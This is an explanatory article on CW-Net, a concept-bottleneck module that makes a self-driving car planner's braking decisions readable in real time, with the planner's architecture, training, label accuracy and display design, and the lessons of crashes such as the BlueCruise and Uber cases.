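# CW-Net: real-time explanations of a self-driving car's decisions for safety drivers, passengers and engineers

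## What is CW-Net, and what problem does it address?

CW-Net, short for Concept-Wrapper Network, is a software module that makes a self-driving car's decisions easier for people to understand. Engineers insert it into the car's planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's next path and speed. The planner then has to score its options through named driving situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and a display shows those names while the car drives. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and at Motional, a company that develops robotaxis, published the method in the journal *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

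CW-Net was built to explain a self-driving car's decisions in real time, for moments when the car stops for no visible reason. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) describes such a stop, on an open road in good weather, as a driver, passenger or test engineer might experience it. Momchil Tomov works at Motional and is one of the *Nature* paper's two senior authors.

Safety drivers, passengers and engineers need different information when a self-driving car brakes unexpectedly. In a test vehicle, a specially trained safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when the car drives unsafely. The driver has very little time to decide whether to do so. If the car has braked for a real hazard that the driver missed, overriding the brakes could cause a collision. If it has braked for nothing, the traffic behind may run into it. The driver also needs to know whether the same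 thing will happen at the next similar spot. A passenger in a robotaxi mostly needs to know whether something is wrong and whether the car is about to move again. An engineer can wait for an answer, but needs to know in much more detail which part of the software ordered the stop and what would have to change to prevent the next one. Unexplained braking can also have serious consequences for others. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* gives the example of a car that brakes inexplicably and blocks an oncoming emergency vehicle.

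### Phantom braking

Braking for a hazard that is not there has a name, phantom braking. Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles*, treat it as a price that cars pay for caution. They borrow signal detection theory, which describes how any detector separates real events from noise. A car needs some threshold for how much evidence of an obstacle is enough to brake. With a low threshold it will miss fewer pedestrians, but it will also stop for a leaf or a plastic bag blowing across the road. A single number, d′, measures how well the system can tell hazards from noise in the first place:

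d′ = Z(correct brake rate) − Z(phantom brake rate)

Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Berge and colleagues give the example of an invented car with a d′ of 1.65. On a cautious setting, the car fails to brake for 1% of real hazards and brakes 75% of the time when there is no hazard. On a permissive setting, it fails to brake for 75% of real hazards and brakes 1% of the time when there is no hazard. The car is equally good at telling hazards from noise on both settings. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both at once takes better sensors or software.

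Real vehicles seem to lean towards caution. Berge and colleagues cite a trial of a driverless shuttle in which people had to cut the tall grass beside the road because it kept setting off the emergency brakes. So it is hard for people in the car to tell whether an unexplained stop is a fault, a cautious setting working as intended, or a sound response to something none of them has noticed.

### Where a stop can come from

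A self-driving car's software runs in stages. Perception turns data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a summary of the scene, which includes the objects around the car, their positions and their speeds. The planner uses that summary to compare trajectories, which are candidate paths with speeds for the next few seconds, and outputs one of them. The controller turns that trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking.

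MIT News uses "planner" for the first two steps together, but it helps to separate them here because a phantom stop can begin in either. The perception summary may contain an object that does not exist, or the planner may respond badly to an accurate summary. Motional's test car could also stop because of a backup system, which braked when the planner's chosen trajectory was unsafe.

Engineers could more easily work out which link was responsible if they could read the planner's reasoning. In a planner built from hand-written rules they can, at least in principle, because it has a rule about stopped vehicles and a record of whether that rule applied. A planner that learns from human driving has no such rule. Training adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until the trajectories it ranks highest resemble those that human drivers took. Anything the network has learned about stopped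 vehicles is spread across those weights, and the values it computes when making a decision aren't labeled with what they represent. An engineer can record every one of them and still not know what in the scene led to the braking. Such a planner is called a black box, and "black-box planner" here means Motional's original neural-network planner, before CW-Net was added.

Learning from recordings adds another difficulty, because the recordings show what drivers did but not why. Someone who slowed near a row of cones may have slowed because of the cones, a worker standing behind them, or a queue of cars further on. The network can pick up any pattern that tends to accompany slowing, including one that no person would consider a reason to slow.

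People who supervise such a car still form a working idea of why it behaves as it does and what it will do next, which psychologists call a mental model. Drivers build theirs mainly by watching the car, which gives weak evidence when several causes can produce the same stop. On Motional's test track, a safety driver repeatedly saw the car stop for a cyclist and wrongly assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. This assumption correctly predicted every stop, and would have kept doing so until the backup system failed to catch a bad trajectory.

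Berge and colleagues observed a related habit in someone outside the car. They put a rider on a bicycle simulator behind a virtual automated car that sometimes braked when nothing was in the way and sometimes failed to brake for a pedestrian at a crossing. The rider stopped whenever the car stopped, and rode on past the pedestrian whenever the car did. The only rider was a co-author, so the demonstration proves very little about cyclists in general, but it illustrates how easily a person can take a car's behaviour as information about the road.

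### What happens when a supervisor misjudges the automation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has documented a fatal example. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 miles per hour in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. Ford's BlueCruise system, which allows hands-free driving but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road, was controlling the steering and speed. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The car ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and avoided it. The Ford hit the back of the Honda, and investigators found no record that the driver or the system had braked or steered beforehand. The Honda's driver died.

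According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the Ford's driver was using the infotainment screen and relied too heavily on the automation. The car monitored his gaze, but a brief glance at the road was enough to reset its distraction timer. In its synopsis of the case, the NTSB gives the probable cause as distraction due to overreliance, with the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor. At highway speed at night, the Ford's collision avoidance systems probably couldn't handle a stationary vehicle. The driver had enough time to see the Honda and avoid it, and the investigators ruled out his experience with the car as a factor.

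So the driver relied on the automation in a situation it could not handle. This may not fully carry over to CW-Net, because the man was an ordinary car owner, not a safety driver, and BlueCruise has no connection with Motional's planner. A display of concepts would probably have done little for someone who was already looking at a different screen. The crash is evidence that misplaced reliance is dangerous, but not that explanations would have prevented it. Safety drivers are trained to keep their eyes on the road, which addresses much of the attention problem. But they cannot be taught which situations a new planner handles badly, because often nobody knows yet. CW-Net's designers hoped to narrow this gap in knowledge.

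### What CW-Net does

The module is a classifier in the middle of an existing learned planner, before the final stage that scores the trajectories. It has a list of concepts, which are named types of driving situations, and computes the probability that each one applies at that moment. This probability is the concept's activation. According to MIT News, the researchers force the final stage to use the concepts when it selects a trajectory, and the car outputs the explanation together with the trajectory in real time. They also trained CW-Net to copy the original planner's driving decisions so that the car would drive about as well as before. Tomov reports that the difference in driving capability was less than 1% in benchmarks against leading driving algorithms.

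Many other methods produce an explanation after the decision. Such an explanation may be easy to understand but have little to do with what the software computed, a criticism Tomov makes of explanations in ordinary language. The team instead wanted explanations that are "causally faithful", meaning that the planner uses the content of the explanation to make the decision it explains.

That claim is only about the planner, not about what is actually on the road. If the network computes a high probability for a stopped vehicle in an empty lane, the display will show a stopped vehicle. This can be the most useful thing it shows a safety driver or an engineer, since it exposes the mistake that is about to stop the car. The claim also does not cover every stop. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, which is too strong because the car also has a backup braking system. Tomov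 reports that the backup system stopped the car in the cyclist test, and the concepts could only reveal that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist.

Eoin Kenny, the paper's lead author, told MIT News that the real-time data "lets you test the system during deployment". A driver who thinks the car is stopping for one thing can check the activations, which may point to a different cause. The same data gives engineers a specific idea to check, when before they had only a report that the car had stopped.

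### Publication history and the planner in the tests

The work first appeared in November 2024 as a preprint, a paper that researchers post before a journal has accepted it. The team had already put CW-Net on a real car. The *Nature* paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, followed nearly two years later. Kenny was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and now works at J.P. Morgan Chase. Julie Shah, who directs MIT's Interactive Robotics Group, is the senior author alongside Tomov. The other authors are Akshay Dharmavaram, Sang Uk Lee, Tung Phan-Minh, Shreyas Rajesh, Yunqing Hu and Laura Major, Motional's chief executive. Seven of the nine, including Tomov, come from Motional, which gave the project access to the inside of a company's planner and to a car that could run it, but also means that the people reporting the results have a stake in them.

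The user studies in the preprint differ from those in the published paper, so any number of participants should be given with its version. The technical detail of how the network works comes from the preprint. In their own accounts of the published version, MIT reports a training set of 130 million example scenes, each with several labelled concepts, and Motional reports a difference of less than 1% in driving. Neither account gives the number of people in the published user studies. *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, from the technology newsletter The Rundown, reports nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts in one online study, and 99 people in a separate study of situational awareness.

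The accounts also differ on where the testing took place. MIT News describes road tests on a private track, while Tomov also mentions public roads around Las Vegas. According to The Rundown, a human was driving the car manually during the public-road recordings used in the study with 99 people. Those participants therefore judged explanations of real traffic scenes in which the planner was not controlling the car.

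Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version of Motional's, competitive in performance but with "notable gaps". The team chose it partly because it would produce surprises. That makes sense for the experiment, since an explanation can't correct a driver's expectations if the planner always meets them. But the choice probably also makes CW-Net look somewhat more useful than it would in a mature system, where the display would have fewer mistakes to reveal. The faults seen on the track belong to the older planner and are not evidence about the software in Motional's current cars.

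## How does CW-Net turn a driving decision into an explanation?

Motional's black-box planner makes each decision by scoring a list of candidate trajectories and choosing the one with the highest score. CW-Net leaves the list alone and changes how the planner works out the scores. In the November 2024 preprint, Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) divide the original planner into four parts, which run in this order:

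1. The scene encoder, H, turns the summary from perception into a list of numbers, h, which describes the scene.
2. The generator, G, produces 146 candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τ₁₄₆.
3. The encoder, E, combines h with one candidate at a time. Each candidate gets its own list of numbers, zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ).
4. The reward layer, R, turns each of those lists into a single score, the reward: rᵢ = R(zᵢ).

The planner picks the trajectory with the highest reward and sends it to the controller.

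One scene therefore produces 146 different versions of zᵢ. A parked van is in the same place in all of them, but E also has to represent what the car would do in each, such as driving on towards the van or braking behind it. R uses only zᵢ to judge a candidate and reduces it to a single number, the reward. If "stop" has a reward of 2.1 and "continue" has 1.8, the car stops, but the rewards don't show whether the van, a cyclist or a quirk of the training data made the difference.

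### Where the rewards come from

The planner is a modified version of DriveIRL, an earlier Motional design that proposes a varied set of trajectories, removes unsafe ones with a simple filter and scores the rest with a learned model. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated DriveIRL in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip, where it handled cars cutting in, sudden braking ahead and hotel drop-off zones.

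In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write down a reward and the software learns behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour, in this case recordings of expert drivers, and works out a reward that would account for it. DriveIRL uses the maximum entropy version of the method, which treats a driver's choice as partly random. The probability that a driver takes trajectory i is

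P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. If one candidate's reward is 1 higher than another's, the model treats it as about 2.7 times as likely. Training raises the rewards of trajectories that resemble what the drivers did.

Some planners still choose a trajectory by scoring candidates. The scorer in *SparseDriveV2* (2026), for example, rates every trajectory in a fixed collection, and the car follows the one with the highest score. CW-Net should therefore suit planners other than Motional's, provided they form a separate description of each candidate before scoring it. A planner that outputs a single trajectory directly would need the module somewhere else.

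### Replacing the reward layer

CW-Net keeps H, G and E, and removes R. Two new parts take its place. The concept classifier, C, reads zᵢ and computes a probability for each concept on its list. A new reward layer, R′, turns those probabilities into a reward. The whole calculation for one candidate is

r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

which runs from the inside outwards: describe the candidate in this scene, name the situation, score it. The planner still chooses the candidate with the highest reward. But R′ never receives zᵢ. Whatever the planner knows about the scene can affect the ranking only by changing a concept's probability, and the car can show those same probabilities to the people inside it.

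The concepts that matter most in the track tests are "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV), "close to another vehicle" (CLOSE) and "close to cyclist" (BIKE). The designers must choose the list of concepts before training. If the list has no concept for a flooded road, the display can't show that the road is flooded, even if E has detected signs of the water. The water could then influence the car only by changing the probabilities of the listed concepts.

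Machine learning researchers call this kind of network a concept bottleneck model. PyC Team's *Concept Bottleneck Models* illustrates it with the decision to cross a road or stop. A concept encoder identifies the colour of the traffic light and whether there is an ambulance from the pixels of an image. A separate predictor then makes the decision from those concepts. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* had already applied the idea to cars, using a layer of understandable concepts both to predict control commands and to explain driving scenes. CW-Net's contribution is to add a bottleneck to a planner that already works and to run the result on a real car.

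### An invented example

The following planner is invented, and far simpler than the real one. It has two candidates, "continue" and "stop", and two concepts, ASV and SLOW. SLOW is the probability that a candidate counts as slow driving, which is 0.1 for "continue" and 0.9 for "stop". The reward layer uses this rule:

reward = ASV × SLOW + (1 − ASV) × (1 − SLOW)

The first half of the rule favours slow trajectories when there is a stopped vehicle ahead, and the second half favours faster ones when there isn't. Suppose that C gives ASV a probability of 0.8. The rewards are then

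continue: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26

stop: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

and the car stops. At an ASV of 0.2 the two rewards change places.

| ASV | Reward for "continue" | Reward for "stop" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | The car stops |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | The car continues |

The arithmetic is the same if C is wrong and the lane is empty. A driver watching ASV can predict that the car will move off once the probability falls below 0.5.

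That prediction depends on knowing the rule. In the real network, training sets the weights in R′, and how high one concept's probability must be to change the decision can depend on all the other concepts. The display shows the probabilities but not how the network combines them, so a driver has to learn from experience how high a probability must be before the car reacts.

The multiplication in the rule also matters, because if the rule added the concepts instead, as in reward = ASV + SLOW, ASV would add 0.8 to both candidates and could never change which one won. To affect the choice, a concept must either interact with something that differs between the candidates or differ between them itself. CW-Net allows a concept to differ between candidates because C reads a separate zᵢ for each trajectory. For example, "approaching stopped vehicle" can be more probable for a trajectory that drives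 on towards the van than for one that stays well back.

### Training

Kenny and colleagues froze H, G and E and trained only the new parts, C and R′. The candidates and their descriptions are therefore the same as in the black-box planner, so any difference in driving must come from C and R′. MIT News writes that CW-Net leaves the original model unaltered. This is true of H, G and E, but R no longer affects where the car goes.

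Freezing E also limits what the explanations can contain, since C has to detect each concept from zᵢ. If E learned to discard some feature of the scene because it didn't help to imitate the recorded drivers, C can't recover that feature, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network is. CW-Net has one loss for each of its two jobs. The concept loss compares the probabilities from C with labels that record which concepts really applied. The copying loss is high when R′ prefers a different trajectory from the one that the black-box planner chose. The total is their average:

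L = ½ (L_concept + L_copy)

The concept loss alone would teach C to name situations but would not teach R′ to drive. If the network were trained only to minimise the copying loss, it could drive well while using the concept probabilities to encode something other than the named concepts, and the names on the display would mean nothing. Averaging the two losses trains the network both to name situations and to drive. This doesn't completely prevent the concept probabilities from encoding other information, because the copying loss can still adjust C. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes this weakness in models that recognise birds, where a score for "curved beak" may track other signs of the species.

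The copying loss trains CW-Net to match the black-box planner's choice, not the human driver's. If the planner brakes for no reason at a certain spot, CW-Net is trained to brake there too. This makes sense because CW-Net is meant to reveal how an existing planner behaves, not to be a better one.

Rare situations need separate treatment. If a cyclist appeared in only one scene in a hundred, a classifier that always gave BIKE a probability near zero would be right 99% of the time and useless to a safety driver. The team used focal loss, which shrinks the contribution of examples that the network already gets right. In its basic form it is

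focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer and γ sets how strongly easy examples shrink. With γ at 0, this is the ordinary loss for a classifier. Take an easy example with p = 0.95 and a hard one with p = 0.3. Under the ordinary loss the hard example counts about 23 times as much as the easy one. With γ at 2, a common setting, it counts about 4,600 times as much. Thousands of empty roads then can't drown out a few cyclists that the network keeps missing.

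### How much data?

The preprint gives training sets of between 70.5 million and 423 million examples. These are much larger than the number of scenes, because each scene supplies an example for every candidate trajectory. At 141 candidates per scene, the figure behind the preprint's totals, the sets come to 500,000 and 3 million scenes. (The planner itself scores 146 candidates, so five per scene don't appear in these totals.)

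Many of the 3 million scenes are probably nearly identical. The preprint reports 80 hours of driving, compared with more than 500 hours for the scoring model in DriveIRL. If all the scenes came from those 80 hours, there would be about ten for every second on the road, and a car's surroundings barely change in a tenth of a second. One stop behind a parked van could supply hundreds of similar scenes, each producing 141 examples, so for a rare concept the number of separate encounters matters more than the number of examples.

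MIT reports 130 million examples for the version published in *Nature*, which is within the preprint's range but matches neither end. The team may have assembled a new training set or counted differently. If each example is a pair of a scene and a candidate, as in the preprint, 130 million examples would come to roughly 920,000 scenes.

### Does the car still drive as well?

Forcing every decision through a short list of concepts could easily make a planner worse, since R′ receives far less information than R did. Kenny and colleagues tested for this in simulation with nuPlan, a public benchmark for planners. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built nuPlan from 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). They sorted the recordings into common and rare types of scenario, so that planners can be scored on particular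 situations as well as overall.

CW-Net and the black-box planner performed almost identically. Tomov puts the difference at less than 1%, but in the preprint, two measures of error differ by 1.1% and 1.3% in scenarios where the car starts from a stop. CW-Net had the lower error on both measures, so these results don't suggest that it drives worse, but the differences are so small that it would be unwise to conclude that concepts improve a planner. Tomov was writing about the published version, whose figures may have changed.

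The preprint shows that CW-Net drives about as well as the planner it was copying. It does not show that CW-Net matched the best planners available, though Tomov's mention of leading driving algorithms could also give that impression. The copied planner's parent design, DriveIRL, had known weaknesses. *TreeIRL* (2025), which presents a later planner, gives examples from nuPlan in which DriveIRL collides and the newer planner does not.

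Planners that match in simulation may also behave differently on the road. *TreeIRL* notes that nuPlan simulates only the planner and uses a simplified model of the world. For a more realistic test, it also reports results from running the car's entire software on more than 600 difficult scenarios based on events around Las Vegas, 17% of which involved harsh braking. Phantom stops are rare, so two planners can have the same average error and still disagree in the few scenes where somebody wants an explanation. This matters more for an engineer who wants to use CW-Net's concepts to diagnose the black-box planner, because the diagnosis applies only where both planners make the same mistake. A driver is less affected, because CW-Net controls the car and the concepts on display are its own.

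### Leaving the original planner in charge

A company that won't accept any change in driving could use what the preprint presents as a parallel variant. R stays where it was and chooses the trajectory. C sits beside it, reads the same zᵢ and sends its probabilities to the display:

driving: rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

display: concepts = C(zᵢ)

The car drives exactly as it did before, because the concepts don't affect the rewards. C also needs no copying loss, so it is trained only on the labels. These are considerable advantages for a planner that has already been through months of safety testing.

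In exchange, the company gives up causal faithfulness. Suppose zᵢ contains clear signs of a cyclist, and C gives BIKE a probability of 0.9. R might barely use the numbers that C relied on. The display would then show "close to cyclist" while the car stopped for some other reason, and a safety driver would trust the planner more than they should. In the full CW-Net, R′ can also give a concept very little weight, but it can use only the concepts.

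The parallel variant is still useful for finding out what information the planner has. If C can't detect cyclists in zᵢ even after careful training, R probably can't make much use of them either. If C detects them easily but the car ignores them, an engineer can look for the fault in the scoring.

### Why concepts and not examples?

CW-Net is the second wrapper from Kenny and Shah. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced the first, the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), for software that plays simple video games. A prototype is a single example that stands for an action. The notes that accompany the code, which appear in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, describe a racing game with prototypes for turning right, turning left, accelerating and braking. When the current scene closely resembles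 the examples for turning left and accelerating, the car does both.

Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the calculation. PW-Net keeps the trained encoder, as CW-Net does, and passes its output through a small network for each prototype. It then measures the distance d between the result and the prototype, and converts that distance into a similarity:

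similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With ε at 0.0001 and natural logarithms, a perfect match has a similarity of about 9.2. The similarity drops to about 0.7 at a distance of 1 and about 0.01 at a distance of 10. To get the strength of an action, PW-Net multiplies the similarities by weights that people set by hand and adds the results. Training adjusts only the small networks.

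Borzillo and colleagues report that PW-Net drove as well as the original software in the racing game, with an average reward of 218.6 against 218.4. In the table-tennis game Pong it did somewhat worse, at 10.7 against 11.9. Learning the prototypes and weights automatically was difficult. One version that did this with a single shared network instead of separate ones scored only 112 in the racing game. Borzillo and colleagues' own design, which also learns its prototypes, scored 219.

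Choosing prototypes by hand becomes impractical as the task gets harder. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated humanoid with 17 continuous controls, where it would be hard to pick a picture that represents each action. Their method selects real examples automatically and matches PW-Net's rewards. In the racing game, though, people thought the hand-picked examples illustrated most actions slightly better.

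City driving poses another problem for prototypes, because a single street scene may contain a parked van, two pedestrians, a green light and a row of cones. If a display showed that the present scene resembled this one, a safety driver would still have to guess which part mattered. A concept such as ASV has a name, and C learns it from many scenes that have little in common apart from a stopped vehicle. It can also be active alongside BIKE or CLOSE, so the designers don't need a separate example for every combination.

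CW-Net needs both a fixed vocabulary and specially labelled data, requirements that Vamshi and Yang count among the main limits of concept methods. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, try to avoid these requirements. Like CW-Net, their method works on frozen driving models and reads the numbers inside the model just before it scores its trajectories. But they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild those numbers from a large set of features while allowing only a few to be active at once. The researchers don't choose the features in advance. They look at the scenes where a feature is strongest and then name it.

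Motzkus and Bernhard test whether a feature affects the driving by replacing its value with its average over the data set and measuring how much the scores change. When they suppressed features associated with errors, the models got better at avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and staying on the road, with no retraining. This approach could uncover a cause of braking that no designer had thought to list. But some features may have no obvious name, and a safety driver has only a second or two to read the display. CW-Net's fixed list suits a safety driver better, as long as the names on it are accurate.

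## What does the display show, and how accurate are its labels?

The safety driver sees CW-Net's output on a dashboard that shows a map of the objects the perception system has detected around the car, the trajectory the planner has chosen, and the activation of each concept as a percentage. The display updates as the car drives.

The map and the percentages can disagree because they come from different stages of the software. Perception supplies the objects on the map, while the concept classifier, C, computes the percentages from zᵢ, the planner's description of both the scene and a candidate trajectory. In the cyclist test on the track, for example, the cyclist appeared on the map while BIKE stayed near zero.

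Each percentage is only the planner's classification of the situation and gives no location. If the display shows an ASV of 80% with three vehicles nearby, the driver can't tell which of them it refers to, and it may refer to none of them. Some other methods show location instead. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, for example, highlights the regions of a camera image that influence the steering. If a highlighted region contains both a traffic cone and the van behind it, an observer learns roughly where the influence came from but not what the network detected there.

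### How often are the labels right?

Kenny and colleagues checked the labels in the preprint on held-out data, meaning examples that they had kept out of training. For a test like this, each probability has to become a yes or a no. A "flag" here is a yes, and the preprint uses four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all the answers, yes and no, that are correct.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct.
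- Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags.
- F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Averaged over the concepts, C found 77% of the real cases (recall), but only 23% of its flags were correct (precision). Its average accuracy was 54% and its average F1 score was 0.31.

F1 scores ranged across the concepts from 0.00 for BIKE to 0.82 for SLOW, the concept for slow driving. SLOW is probably one of the easiest to detect, because each candidate trajectory includes its speeds and C doesn't have to identify anything in the street.

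ASV matters most for phantom braking. Its accuracy was 0.55, its precision 0.20 and its recall 0.89, which together imply that about 123 of every 1,000 scenes really had a stopped vehicle ahead. If N is the number of such scenes in a set of 1,000, C flags 0.89N of them and misses 0.11N. A precision of 0.20 means four wrong flags for every correct one, or 4 × 0.89N = 3.56N wrong flags. The errors therefore total 3.67N. An accuracy of 0.55 means 450 errors in 1,000 scenes, so N is 450 / 3.67, or about 123.

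| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 109 | 14 | 123 |
| No stopped vehicle ahead | 437 | 440 | 877 |
| Total | 546 | 454 | 1,000 |

The counts are approximate, since the preprint's figures are rounded.

The 55% accuracy is a poor measure of how well C detects stopped vehicles, because they are uncommon and never flagging ASV would score nearly 88%. There is a stopped vehicle ahead about 12% of the time, so if ASV were flagged by coin toss, 12% of the flags would be correct. For C the figure is 20%, which means that it does detect something, but a high ASV is still only weak evidence of a stopped vehicle. A low ASV is fairly good evidence that the road ahead has none, since the chance of one falls to 3% when C doesn't flag it.

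This may matter less than it seems to a safety driver, who can usually see whether there is a stopped vehicle and wants to know what the planner is responding to, but it matters a lot to anyone who uses the dashboard to check for things on the road they may have missed.

### What the percentages mean

The scores depend on a threshold, the probability above which an answer counts as a yes. Kenny and colleagues don't state which one they used. The measure d′, which Berge and colleagues applied to phantom braking, makes it possible to estimate how much the choice matters. C flags 89% of the real cases and about 50% of the other scenes, so

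d′ = Z(0.89) − Z(0.50) ≈ 1.2

The same network can score very differently depending on the threshold the researchers choose. If the usual normal-curve model holds, a stricter threshold could cut C's wrong flags from 50% of the scenes without a stopped vehicle to 5%, or from 437 to about 44 in the same 1,000 scenes. Precision would rise to nearly 50% and accuracy to nearly 88%, but recall would drop to about 34%, so C would find only 42 of the 123 stopped vehicles.

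Drivers see a percentage, not a flag, so the table's threshold doesn't affect them directly. But 70% on the display may not mean a 70% chance that the concept applies. It means that only if the classifier is calibrated, so that a concept applies in about 70% of the moments when the classifier gives it 70%.

Focal loss, which the team used so that rare situations would count for more in training, works against this. Suppose γ is 2 and the evidence in a scene really supports a 12% chance of a stopped vehicle. The average focal loss for an output p is then

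0.12 × (1 − p)² × (−ln p) + 0.88 × p² × (−ln(1 − p))

and the output that makes this smallest is about 32%, not 12%. In the same way, a true chance of 88% becomes about 68%. The loss pulls the percentages towards the middle. The actual numbers in CW-Net may differ, because the copying loss also adjusts C, but there is no reason to expect them to be literal probabilities.

MIT News writes that the large training set enables CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The preprint's results seem inconsistent with this. The network in the *Nature* version may be more accurate, since its training set was a different size, but The Rundown reports that the published paper's supplementary results also contain classification errors.

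### Can a wrong label still be useful?

Kenny and colleagues reply that a wrong label can still be informative, because it can reveal what the planner confuses. For example, if ASV is high when the lane is empty except for a traffic cone, the planner may be treating the cone as a stopped vehicle.

The reply works best for the car that CW-Net is driving. If C wrongly gives ASV a high value, the new reward layer, R′, uses that value, whether the mistake began in the encoder or in C.

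Even so, most wrong labels can't have much effect on the driving. If each of the 437 wrong ASV flags made the car brake, it would brake needlessly in more than four scenes out of ten, and CW-Net could not have driven almost identically to the black-box planner in simulation. R′ learned its weights from C's outputs, including its mistakes, so if C gives ASV a moderately high value on half of all empty roads, R′ can learn to ignore such values. A wrong label therefore points to a real fault in the driving only if the car does something odd at the same time.

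For an engineer studying the black-box planner, the reply is weaker. That planner never uses C's output, so a mistake in C could have several causes:

- The encoder's numbers may be nearly the same for a cone and a stopped van. The original reward layer reads those numbers too, so it can't tell the two apart either. This is a confused planner.
- The numbers may differ clearly, but C may have learned the boundary badly, perhaps from too few examples. The original reward layer might handle both situations correctly. This is only a poor classifier.
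- The label may be at fault. Somebody has to decide how near "close to another vehicle" is, and a scene just beyond the limit counts as an error even if neither network has confused anything.

The accuracy scores alone can't identify which of these causes is responsible, because all of them lower the scores in the same way. An engineer could separate the first two by training a larger classifier on the same numbers. If it distinguishes cones from vans, C was the weak part, and if not, the encoder probably was. The engineer could then run the black-box planner on the same scenes to see whether it also brakes.

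BIKE's accuracy was only 0.21, or 790 errors in every 1,000 examples. According to The Rundown, the team had not configured the experimental planner to use cyclists as an input, so zᵢ should contain little information about them. That would explain why C couldn't detect cyclists, but not why its accuracy was so low, since never flagging a cyclist would probably have scored far better. If no more than 10 of every 1,000 examples had a cyclist nearby, at least 780 of the 790 errors were flags for cyclists who weren't there.

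On the track, however, BIKE stayed below 1% with a real cyclist in front of the car. Both results could be true if the threshold for BIKE was extremely low, or if something about the track made the network behave differently than on the held-out data. Either way, the score of 0.00 is poor evidence about what the driver would see, because someone reading only the table would expect BIKE to be active almost constantly.

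### Comparing a car park with a track

Kenny and colleagues also compared the activations in a car park with those on a large track. This comparison doesn't need a correct label for every moment. A car park has parked cars all around and a large track is mostly open, so CLOSE should be higher on average in the car park. If the averages didn't differ, the names would be hard to defend.

This check is also easy to pass. If a stopped vehicle were ahead in 40% of the moments in the car park and 2% of those on the track (these shares are invented), a classifier as imprecise as the one for ASV would flag about 66% of the moments in the car park and 51% on the track. With enough recordings that difference would be unmistakable, yet almost every flag on the track would be wrong. Comparing places can therefore show that the activations respond to the surroundings, but not whether a driver should believe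 the one currently on the screen.

The car also drives more slowly and turns more tightly in a car park than on a track, so a concept that tracked low speed could be mistaken for a measure of nearby vehicles. To rule that out, the team would need to drive through the same place at the same speed with and without the parked cars.

### The time it takes to read

Drivers have to look away from the road to read the display's percentages. The Rundown, drawing on the team's project page, reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that displays in production cars must avoid distraction. It doesn't report how many seconds drivers needed. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 27 metres during a two-second look at a screen.

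Numbers that keep changing may be an especially bad format. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025) tested displays that help drivers on country roads decide when to overtake. Participants described distances that updated every second as a major distraction, though one of them also said the numbers made it easier to prepare for an opportunity to overtake. CW-Net's percentages may be harder to use than a distance, because there are several of them and the driver first has to know what each one implies.

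More explanation doesn't always help. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), people learning to drive on a race track received instructions about the path to follow, and one group also heard the reasons. The instructions were imprecise enough to require guesswork. Learners who had only the instructions could still keep to the path, but the researchers suspect that adding the reasons overloaded the other group and held back its progress. Trained safety drivers would probably cope better than these learners.

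Showing uncertainty can also change how people supervise a car. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes two earlier experiments with different outcomes. In one, a simple humanlike symbol for the car's uncertainty increased trust and awareness of the situation. In the other, by Helldin and colleagues, drivers who saw abstract bars trusted the automation less but took control sooner. The second result may be better for a safety driver in an experimental car.

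When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its operator was responsible for both monitoring diagnostic messages and intervening. Lina Karam, an engineering professor, told the Arizona radio station KJZZ (2018) that these two duties contradicted each other. The NTSB later found that the operator had been looking towards her phone, so the crash doesn't show that the diagnostic screen was to blame. Karam's objection still applies to any display a driver has to study while supervising the car.

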